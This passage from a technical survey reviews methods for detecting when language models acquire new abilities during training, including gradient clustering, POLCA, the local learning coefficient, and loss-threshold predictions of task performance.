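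Real models have millions of parameters, so nobody can read such a table directly. One method compares whole gradients at a single checkpoint, and another follows the gradients along a few chosen directions throughout training.

### Clustering tokens by gradient

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. If a few quanta are useful often and most are useful rarely, following a power law, then learning them in order of frequency makes the average loss fall as a power law too. To look for quanta in a real model, they assume that two tokens will have similar gradients if the model uses the same mechanism to predict both.

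They used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above about 0.9).
2. Compute the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the parameters in the attention and MLP layers.
3. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
4. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs in all.
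5. Sort the tokens into 400 clusters by these angles, using spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups items from their pairwise similarities.

Many of the clusters were coherent. In most of them the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued numerical sequences and the correct next number varied between examples. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, and another contained the commas after phrases such as "A few moments later".

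The choice of tokens limits what this method can find. Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, because a model has no working mechanism to detect on tokens it gets wrong. This leaves out any ability that is still forming. They also removed tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the context, partly because the method seemed to have trouble grouping these examples of copying, the ability whose emergence researchers have documented best.

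The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster. Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. For example, the answer to a sum written in French might depend on both arithmetic and French number words. When they compared token losses across Pythia models of different sizes, some fell at one size, but most fell at several. They take this to mean that most tokens are polygenic, and they describe the method's assumption of one quantum per token as probably unrealistic. A sharp drop on one token could also be noise, since they had only one run per model size. If learning is continuous, the distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens is meaningless.

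The cluster sizes test the theory only weakly. Michaud and colleagues used the rate at which loss falls with model size to predict that the sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, which supports the basic idea. But the cluster sizes on the artificial task gave an exponent of about −1.1, when the true value was −1.4.

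The clusters come from a finished model, so they don't show when the model learned each skill. A developer could estimate this by averaging the token losses in each cluster at every earlier checkpoint and looking for a drop. However, the tokens in a cluster may share a mechanism at the end of training that they did not share when their losses fell.

### Splitting a token's loss change by direction

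Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method that allows one token to depend on several skills. It does the same calculation as the table above, but uses directions that combine many parameters instead of single parameters.

To choose the directions, they use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. They expect gradients to vary a lot between examples along such directions, which may therefore separate different kinds of prediction. The procedure is:

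1. At the first chosen checkpoint, find the direction of highest curvature. At each later one, do the same after removing the directions already in the set, so that every new direction is perpendicular to the others.
2. For each token and direction, estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the token's loss between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a "projected loss" curve for each token and direction.
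4. Drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training, since it probably reflects oscillation. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of similar curves and leaves outliers unassigned.

A token can therefore belong to one cluster along one direction and a different cluster along another.

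In step 2, the first-order estimate for a token *x* and a direction *b* is

(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance moved along *b*) = ⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

where θₜ is the list of parameters at checkpoint *t* and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The slope usually changes along the way, so the second-order version adds

½ × (curvature of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance moved along *b*)²

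Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead estimate each token's curvature from the curvature of the average loss along *b*. They multiply that curvature by the change in the token's slope between the two checkpoints and divide by the change in the average slope.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 and a curvature of 4 along some direction. If the parameters move 0.1 along it, the first-order estimate is −0.20 nats and the correction is +0.02, for a total of −0.18. In the arithmetic experiment below, the two versions were very similar on average. (The paper's table gives a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between them, which are almost certainly the wrong way round.)

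The distance moved along a direction is the same for every token, so in the first-order version tokens differ only in their gradients. POLCA in effect groups tokens whose gradients along one direction changed similarly over training, while Michaud and colleagues group tokens whose full gradients are similar at a single point in training.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and followed the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 test problems. They recorded losses and gradients every 20 steps and used 50 directions. Each digit position is one skill, and carrying is another. In 47 + 38, for example, the tens digit is 8 rather than 7 because the units add up to more than nine.

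Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, because the model learns them at different rates. It didn't separate digits that need a carry from those that don't. With POLCA, the first direction isolated the thousands digit, and along the second, 90% of the digits in one cluster needed a carry. The researchers repeated the analysis with other kinds of curve and other directions:

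| Curves that were clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Token loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in token loss between checkpoints | 52% | 0% |
| First-order changes along 50 single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Squared gradients along the POLCA directions | 66% | 28% |
| POLCA, first-order | 95% | 31% |
| POLCA, second-order | 97% | 36% |
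| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |

In random sums, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry, so clustering on ordinary loss, at 51%, hardly separated carrying. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because its highest share is the best of up to 50 clusterings, while ordinary loss has only one.

The last row shows that random directions isolated carrying almost as well as high-curvature ones, so most of POLCA's success on this skill probably comes from using gradients rather than from choosing high-curvature directions. That choice had a much larger effect on the number of hidden breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question and point out that one direction may mix several concepts.

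They define a hidden breakthrough as one that happens after the average loss has flattened, which in this experiment was at step 1,000. To date each breakthrough, they find the step where each token's projected loss bends most, using the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, and average these steps within each cluster. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if its average is later than step 1,000.

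This test is lenient because it requires neither a large drop nor similar dates within a cluster. A cluster of flat, noisy curves with bends scattered over all 10,000 steps would average around step 5,000 and pass. The low figure for random directions suggests that such noise isn't the whole explanation, but loss tends to oscillate along high-curvature directions, and some oscillation may remain after filtering. The formula as printed also finds the end of a drop in loss, although the researchers describe it as the start, so a drop that began before step 1,000 and ended after it would count as hidden.

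A breakthrough along one direction may also leave what the model can do unchanged. If the loss on a token suddenly falls by 3 nats along one direction and rises by 2.9 along the others, the model's probability for that token barely changes. In that case, POLCA has detected a change in how the model makes a prediction, and the developer still has to check the total loss or test the ability.

### Grammar in English text

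For ordinary text, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia, and analysed 12,600 validation tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose.

To name the clusters, the researchers tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. At each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and called the label simple if it needed at most two tags. Twenty-two of the 26 remaining directions had at least one cluster with a simple label. They then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster.

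One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its projected loss dropped while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Along another direction, the projected losses of two clusters moved in opposite ways. One cluster contained appositive phrases, which rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar-looking phrases that aren't appositives, such as items in a list. A model that treats every noun phrase after a comma as an appositive would get the list items wrong, so improving on one group could plausibly hurt the other at first. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a simpler skill, completing nouns that span several tokens, and showed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

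These results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A direction can produce several clusters, and each has four positions where a simple label might fit. Labelling random groups of tokens of the same size would show how often they get simple labels too. Hand labelling also makes it easy to see a skill in examples that share only a common word. A stricter check would be to write new sentences that fit the label and others that nearly fit, and see whether their projected losses move as predicted.

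### Distant checkpoints and the optimizer

First-order estimates are reliable only over short distances. If the parameters in the earlier example move by 1 instead of 0.1, the first-order estimate is −2 nats, but the second-order correction is +2, so the loss doesn't change at all. Kangaslahti and colleagues had a checkpoint every 20 steps for arithmetic and every 200 for English. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is probably too far for the estimates to be trustworthy without further checks. One check is to compare the estimated change in each token's loss with the actual change, using the whole parameter update instead of a few directions. (The contributions of 50 directions can add up to the full change only if nearly all the movement that matters lies along them.)

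Mircea and colleagues ran this check for single training steps, and the correlation between estimated and actual changes was close to 1 after the slowdown in their loss curves. They moved the parameters a little way along the update and measured every token's loss again. This gives the slope along that direction for all the tokens in a batch with one extra forward pass, instead of a gradient computation for each token. The same method works for any direction, so POLCA's slopes could take less compute than full gradients. Finding the high-curvature directions still takes a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models will need a set of directions that takes less.

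Michaud and colleagues' method needs the full gradients. Computing the similarities took them a few hours on one GPU even for the smallest Pythia model, and they describe the method as not very principled or scalable.

Cosine similarity between raw gradients also doesn't account for the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the parameters move directly against the average gradient. For tokens A and B alone, that average is (−0.75, −0.25), so a learning rate of 0.2 gives a step of (0.15, 0.05). Token A's loss then falls by 0.275 nats and token B's rises by 0.025. But most language models use Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam moves both parameters by the same amount, say 0.1, and both losses fall (by 0.15 and 0.05). So whether two tokens' gradients are similar or opposed doesn't determine whether both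 losses will fall. POLCA partly avoids this problem because it uses the distance the parameters actually moved.

### Opposed gradients and the slowdown in loss

To test their explanation of the early slowdown in loss, that token gradients increasingly oppose each other, Mircea and colleagues measure how far the changes in different tokens' losses cancel out:

*D* = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of their absolute values)

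Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −0.55, −0.50, +0.60 and +0.35 nats. The changes sum to −0.10 and their absolute values to 2.0, so *D* is 0.95. The average size of a change, *M*, is 0.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only *M* × (1 − *D*) = 0.025 nats.

The researchers found similar values of *D* and *M* after the slowdown when they compared each checkpoint with the one at twice as many steps. During the slowdown, *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which by itself would make the average loss improve 1.5 times more slowly. *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed the improvement by another factor of ten. So the loss on a typical token may still be changing by half a nat when the average curve looks almost flat. New abilities could easily develop during this period, although much of the change may just be losses moving up and down.

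*D* also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, because more of the changes cancel over short intervals. In one experiment, *D* dropped abruptly when the researchers switched to checkpoints ten times as far apart, so comparisons of *D* are fair only if the intervals are chosen in the same way.

Mircea and colleagues apply the same formula to the token gradients, one parameter at a time, and then average over parameters. For tokens A and B, the formula gives 0.40 for the first parameter and 0.67 for the second. Both tokens still improved under the original step, so *D* for their losses is zero. Whether opposed gradients lead to opposed loss changes depends on the update. In the real models, gradient opposition was already high at the start of training and approached its maximum as the loss began to fall more slowly. They conclude that gradient opposition was the main reason the loss changes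 cancelled.

Measuring the opposition between token gradients exactly takes a separate backward pass for each token, or roughly a thousand times the usual compute. The exact measurements cover only models with up to 144 million parameters, and the results for the rest come from an approximation that needs less compute. The approximation showed the same pattern but consistently underestimated the opposition.

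They also tested whether the slowdown happens because the loss becomes more sharply curved and updates overshoot for some tokens. The curvature along the updates fell as the decrease in loss slowed.

This account is incomplete. Token gradients must nearly cancel whenever the average loss is hard to improve, so a high *D* partly restates the slowdown. It doesn't explain why the gradients cancel so early, when the loss can still fall much further. The theory also doesn't easily explain why larger models had more opposed gradients on average, yet changes in their token losses cancelled less after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more parameters on which token gradients still agree, and they did find more such parameters.

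### Tracing why a feature appears

In the induction circuit, a previous-token head records at "Dursley" that the token before it was "Mr". That record hardly helps the model predict what comes straight after "Dursley", so it isn't obvious why training would produce it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, address this by splitting the gradient according to the path it takes through the network. For a feature stored at one layer and one position in the text, the gradient has three parts:

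- The direct part comes from predicting the next token and passes through the stored vector.
- The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, whose attention heads can look back at this position.
- The shared part never passes through this vector. It can still help to create the feature because the model applies the same parameters at every position.

The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. To measure how much each contributed, the researchers train the model and find the feature with a linear probe, a linear regression from the model's internal vectors to the feature's value. They then retrain the model with the same seed and data order. At each step, they calculate how much closer each part of the update brings the feature to its value in the finished model, and sum these contributions over training. They keep separate running averages of the three parts inside Adam,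 so the contributions refer to the steps the optimizer actually took.

They applied this to a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent the board, but not reliably. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others make no difference until later. The 95% confidence intervals for the contributions were:

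| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The squares that don't affect the next move get no clear direct contribution, but the model still learns something about them from the other two parts. This fits the probe results, which were better for the squares that do affect the next move.

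Rofin and colleagues also trained models with the pre-cached part removed. These models could not learn an artificial task that needs a two-layer circuit similar to an induction head. In models trained on children's stories, the removal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, but probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well. In the ordinary story model, the pre-cached part started contributing to one feature, a token's position in the original story, partway through training. This could indicate that a new circuit was forming, but the evidence comes from only one feature in one small model.

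This method explains a feature only after the fact, because it requires a finished model, an already chosen feature, and a second training run. Developers therefore can't use it for warnings during the first run. Gemma 2 was too expensive to retrain, so the researchers could estimate the balance between the direct and pre-cached parts only near the final checkpoint.

Theory can sometimes predict what the gradients will produce at the very start of training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analyse attention-only transformers that start from very small parameters and use plain gradient descent on the full dataset. They show that each set of parameters first approximates a simple statistic of the text. The output parameters reflect which token tends to follow which, and grow in proportion to the number of steps. The parameters that decide what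 a head copies grow with roughly the square of the number of steps. Those that decide where it attends grow with roughly the fourth power, so doubling the number of steps multiplies them by about 16. This gives one reason why attention patterns can appear late and quickly without any sudden change in the data. The proof covers only a limited number of early steps, but they found that their formulas matched the learned parameters for some time afterwards.

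### The gradient norm as an alarm

Training software usually logs the norm (the length) of the average gradient, so a developer could watch it for free and investigate when it jumps. For a small update, Mircea and colleagues write the change in average loss as

change in loss ≈ (length of the update) × (gradient norm) × (cosine of the angle between them)

With the other two factors fixed, a larger gradient norm means the loss falls faster, so the norm often repeats information already in the loss slope. The norm can also change for reasons unrelated to a new ability, such as an unusual batch or a different mix of data. Mircea and colleagues found that larger models gained most of their early lead through larger gradient norms in the first steps of training, when no model had learned much beyond simple statistics.

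The norm also has the same weakness as the average loss. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and each of those tokens has a gradient of length 50. Together they can add at most 0.005 to the length of the average gradient. If that length is normally 0.5, the change is at most 1%, which the variation between batches could easily hide. The change can be even smaller because gradients can partly cancel when averaged. For example, the gradients of tokens A and B have lengths of 2.06 and 1.12, but their average has a length of only 0.79.

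Averaging the squared lengths of the separate token gradients avoids the cancellation and approximates Fisher information. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, point out that Fisher information spiked in Chen and colleagues' BERT models when the grammatical attention pattern formed. So monitoring gradient size can detect a change that affects much of the text. But squaring removes the gradient's sign, so the result doesn't show whether a given parameter change would lower or raise a token's loss. This may be why squared gradients separated carrying so poorly in the addition experiment. A jump in the gradient norm is a reason to save extra checkpoints and look at token losses, but by itself it is weak evidence of a new ability.

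### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues instead measure how many ways a model's parameters can change without raising its loss much. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. It describes the shape of the loss around a checkpoint and is not a gradient.

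Start at a point where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, roughly in proportion to ε^λ (ignoring a logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two parameters, *u* and *v*, three simple losses give:

| Loss | λ | How much the region shrinks when ε falls 100-fold |
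|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1 | 100 times |
| *u*² (changing *v* has no effect) | 1/2 | 10 times |
| *u*⁴ (changing *v* has no effect) | 1/4 | About 3 times |

A low coefficient means that many changes to the parameters leave the loss nearly the same, so the coefficient also measures how simple the model is. The Hessian at the minimum can't fully rank these cases. In the second row, it shows that *v* has no effect, but in the third row, the Hessian is zero in every direction even though *u* still affects the loss.

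Nobody can compute the volume for a real model, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start at a checkpoint and take small gradient steps with added noise, plus a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = *nβ* × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *β* sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If *nβ* is 1,000 and the sampled parameters have an average loss 0.05 nats higher, the estimate is 50.

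They tracked this estimate in a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. Wherever the curve was briefly flat, they marked the boundary between two stages, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use token positions |
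| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed, and the coefficient fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Unlike a test for induction heads, this procedure doesn't require the developer to know what to look for. The results suggest that an ability may start to develop early. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to interact during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's output changed measurably. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

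However, the researchers searched for changes after drawing the boundaries. Many properties of a model change during training, so finding one that changes in most stages isn't very surprising. No matching change was known for the last stage, and the fall in the coefficient during the third stage is still unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues present the link as a correlation and expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to create separate stages. An ability that affects one token in 10,000 would probably not create its own stage.

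The theory defines the coefficient at a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates as long as the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, so the result depends partly on the sampler's settings. Before looking for an ability that explains a boundary, a developer should check that the boundary stays in place when those settings change.

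## Predicting task performance from a loss threshold

A developer may only need to predict when a model will start to pass a test, without explaining what changes inside it. Du and colleagues try to predict this from the average pre-training loss alone. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues' definition compares small models with large ones, but the loss-based definition also applies to two checkpoints of the same run.

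### A threshold near 2.2 nats

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The models had the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets:

| Type of task | English | Chinese | Performance as loss falls |
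|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 nats |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 nats |

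When they plotted performance against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on roughly the same curve for each dataset. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. The three models separated on most tasks when performance was plotted against compute instead. This comparison is better evidence than the high correlations the paper also reports, because almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

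On the exams and word problems, performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2 nats, so a model just past this threshold is barely better than chance.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence for the shared curves. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. These runs largely fell on the same curves, but all of them stayed close to chance on the exams and word problems. Only the three long runs therefore support the threshold, and runs that differ only in seed can learn a task at different times. The threshold shared by four datasets is also less surprising than it looks, since GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is an exam much like MMLU.

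The evidence from published models was inconclusive. The LLaMA and Pythia models mostly followed a shared curve on tasks other than MMLU and GSM8K, but the largest Pythia model never beat chance on those two, and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints were unavailable.

### Chance under a continuous score

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, to check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the bend. For a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and that option's target value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower Brier score is better.

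Two models that ignore the question can get different Brier scores. A model that always gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if each letter is right equally often. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore only mean that the model has become less overconfident, so Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as better than chance. By that standard, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, as on the other two measures.

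They think the same mistake explains why jumps in Google's LaMDA models seemed to disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. They read the published plots as showing that only the largest model beat chance, which would mean the smooth improvement among the smaller models wasn't progress on the task. This reading depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options.

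A model can have some knowledge and still have a Brier score above 0.75. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one option per question and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2, although 40% is well above chance. But accuracy and the probability of the right option were also flat, so the reply holds up for the two exams. It doesn't cover GSM8K, where the researchers scored only exact answers and could have missed partial progress.

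### The model size at the threshold

Du and colleagues use their definition to explain why abilities appear at a certain model size. They start from an established formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters when the number of training tokens is fixed:

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

Here *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which no increase in size removes, and *α* sets how quickly the loss falls with size. *N*₀ is a reference size, at which the loss is exactly 1 nat above *L*∞. If the threshold is *η*, the ability appears when *L*(*N*) is below *η*:

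1. Subtract the irreducible loss: (*N*₀/*N*)^*α* < *η* − *L*∞
2. Raise both sides to the power 1/*α*: *N*₀/*N* < (*η* − *L*∞)^(1/*α*)
3. Solve for the size: *N* > *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

Smaller models are at chance and larger ones improve with size, which is the pattern that Wei and colleagues reported. But the required size is extremely sensitive to the threshold because *α* is usually small. With *α* at 0.1, the formula raises the gap to the power −10:

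| Threshold minus irreducible loss (nats) | Required size, as a multiple of *N*₀ |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | About 390 |
| 0.50 | 1,024 |
| 0.45 | About 2,900 |
| 0.40 | About 9,500 |

If *N*₀ is a million parameters, lowering the threshold by 0.05 nats raises the forecast from 1 billion parameters to 2.9 billion. With a gap of 0.50 nats, lowering *α* from 0.10 to 0.08 also raises the multiple from 1,024 to about 5,800.

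An error in the irreducible loss is just as harmful, and the irreducible loss is hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula several times, each time using 128 different training runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

A developer can read a single run's loss directly, but forecasting when the loss will cross the threshold involves a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the loss is 2.25 nats and falls by 0.05 every time the number of tokens doubles. It will reach an estimated threshold of 2.20 after one more doubling. If the true threshold is 2.18, the run needs 1.4 doublings, or 32% more total tokens than forecast.

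### Losses on different text

The value of 2.2 nats applies only to Du and colleagues' corpus and tokenizer, as they acknowledge. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 550 nats. The average loss is 2.2 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, but 2.75 if it splits the passage into 200, even though the model gives the passage the same probability. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens, which gives 550/(1,000 × ln 2), or 0.79 bits per byte, in both cases.

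No such conversion exists for a difference in training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings hardly affected the relationship. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer generally had a small effect, once they measured loss in bits per byte. Changing the training data shifted it substantially. Two of their models have the same architecture, 417 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training:

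| Training data | Average loss on five sets of general text | Average loss on the answers to five tests | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting answers to exam questions. For comparison, Mamba, whose architecture is very different from a transformer's, had an average answer loss of 3.88 after training on FineWeb-Edu, a difference of only 0.16 from its transformer counterpart.

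The table uses the same validation text for both models, as Du and colleagues suggest when comparing models with different training data, but the choice of that text can reverse the comparison. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, another large collection of text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when the validation text was code in 100 programming languages. One likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, so a C4 model has to be better overall to reach the same loss on code.

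The training mix may also determine whether a threshold exists. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and other researchers mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it uses where it reduces the loss most. On this account, a model learns the biographies only when they make up enough of the text or the model is large enough, so its loss on web text doesn't determine which facts it knows.

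### Predicting the loss on the answers first

Even with a fixed corpus and tokenizer, two models with the same average loss can have different losses on a task's answers. In a corpus that is 90% prose and 10% mathematics, one model could have a loss of 2.2 nats on both, while another has 2.1 on prose and 3.1 on mathematics. Both average 2.2, but the second could be much worse at word problems. Du and colleagues' shared curves suggest that models trained on the same data rarely differ this much, but nothing guarantees it.

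Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore predict the loss on the answers and convert it to accuracy:

1. Train a set of small models on the same data as the planned large one. They trained 16, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.
2. Measure each model's answer loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes.
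3. Fit a formula that gives the answer loss from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*: *L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives accuracy from the answer loss: accuracy = *b* + *a*/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))
5. Put the planned model's size and number of tokens into the formula from step 3, and put the resulting loss into the curve from step 4.

In step 4, if *k* is negative, *b* is the accuracy of a model with very high loss, *a* + *b* is the highest possible accuracy, and *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two. For example, with *b* = 0.25, *a* = 0.75, *k* = −10 and *L*₀ = 0.8 bits per byte, accuracy rises from 26% to 34% as the loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, then to 63% as the loss falls to 0.8. As Schaeffer and colleagues argued, accuracy can rise sharply while the loss falls steadily.

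The small models used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of both targets' accuracy on four of eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and number of training tokens, the average error was over 30 points.

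Answer loss wasn't always the best intermediate step. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the relative error on MMLU was 0.7% with answer loss and 5.0% with the average loss on C4. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was 11.4% with answer loss and 1.9% with C4 loss. The researchers suggest that C4 may cover some of the same subjects as the tests. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's answer loss fluctuated more across its last ten checkpoints.

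The method has a more basic limitation when an ability is emergent. If every small model is at chance, their results all lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and many different curves fit them equally well. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this by choosing a format in which small models already beat chance. The model scores the full text of each option, and its answer is the option with the lowest loss per byte. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter, which Bhagia and colleagues say models can't do until they have several billion parameters.

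The MMLU threshold may therefore partly reflect learning to answer with letters. Du and colleagues seem to have used letters, since they refer to the MMLU options as A to D. But they describe the RACE prompts as similar to the MMLU prompts, and performance on RACE improved from the start, so the format probably isn't the whole explanation.

For a checkpoint whose average loss is already known, there is another way to estimate the answer loss. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) proposed a formula that links the losses on two sets of text:

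answer loss ≈ *K* × (validation loss − *E*ᵥ)^*κ* + *E*ₐ

*E*ᵥ and *E*ₐ are the irreducible losses on the validation text and the answers, and the researcher fits *K* and *κ*. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the formula worked well across architectures and training settings, though less well for some checkpoints early in training. However, it doesn't predict accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, a Mamba model's answer loss followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

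### How often the prediction works

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many were predictable, meaning that performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of them (39%) were predictable. On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Loss may still be informative for the other 61%. A task that stays at chance until 2.2 nats and then improves would count as a breakthrough, and therefore as unpredictable, even though Du and colleagues' threshold would describe it well. Whether a trend appears also depends on the range of the models' losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the losses were too close together, but showed one in another study with a wider range. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed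 direction in one study and improved smoothly in the other, which used more answer choices per question. A curve from one developer's set-up may therefore not hold in another's, even for a test with the same name.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic about comparisons that keep the training data fixed. They trained two versions of the transformer that place the normalization layers differently, and on several tasks both versions' accuracy followed the same trend with loss. They even say that loss fully captures capability when the data is fixed. But they had to choose tasks on which very small models already show some progress, so this check leaves out abilities that appear only later.

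### Equal loss, different performance

Two models with the same loss but different abilities would most directly challenge a loss threshold. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced such models in three ways: by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by using a larger model, and by adding a training objective designed to worsen downstream performance. In the first case, downstream accuracy kept rising although the loss stayed flat.

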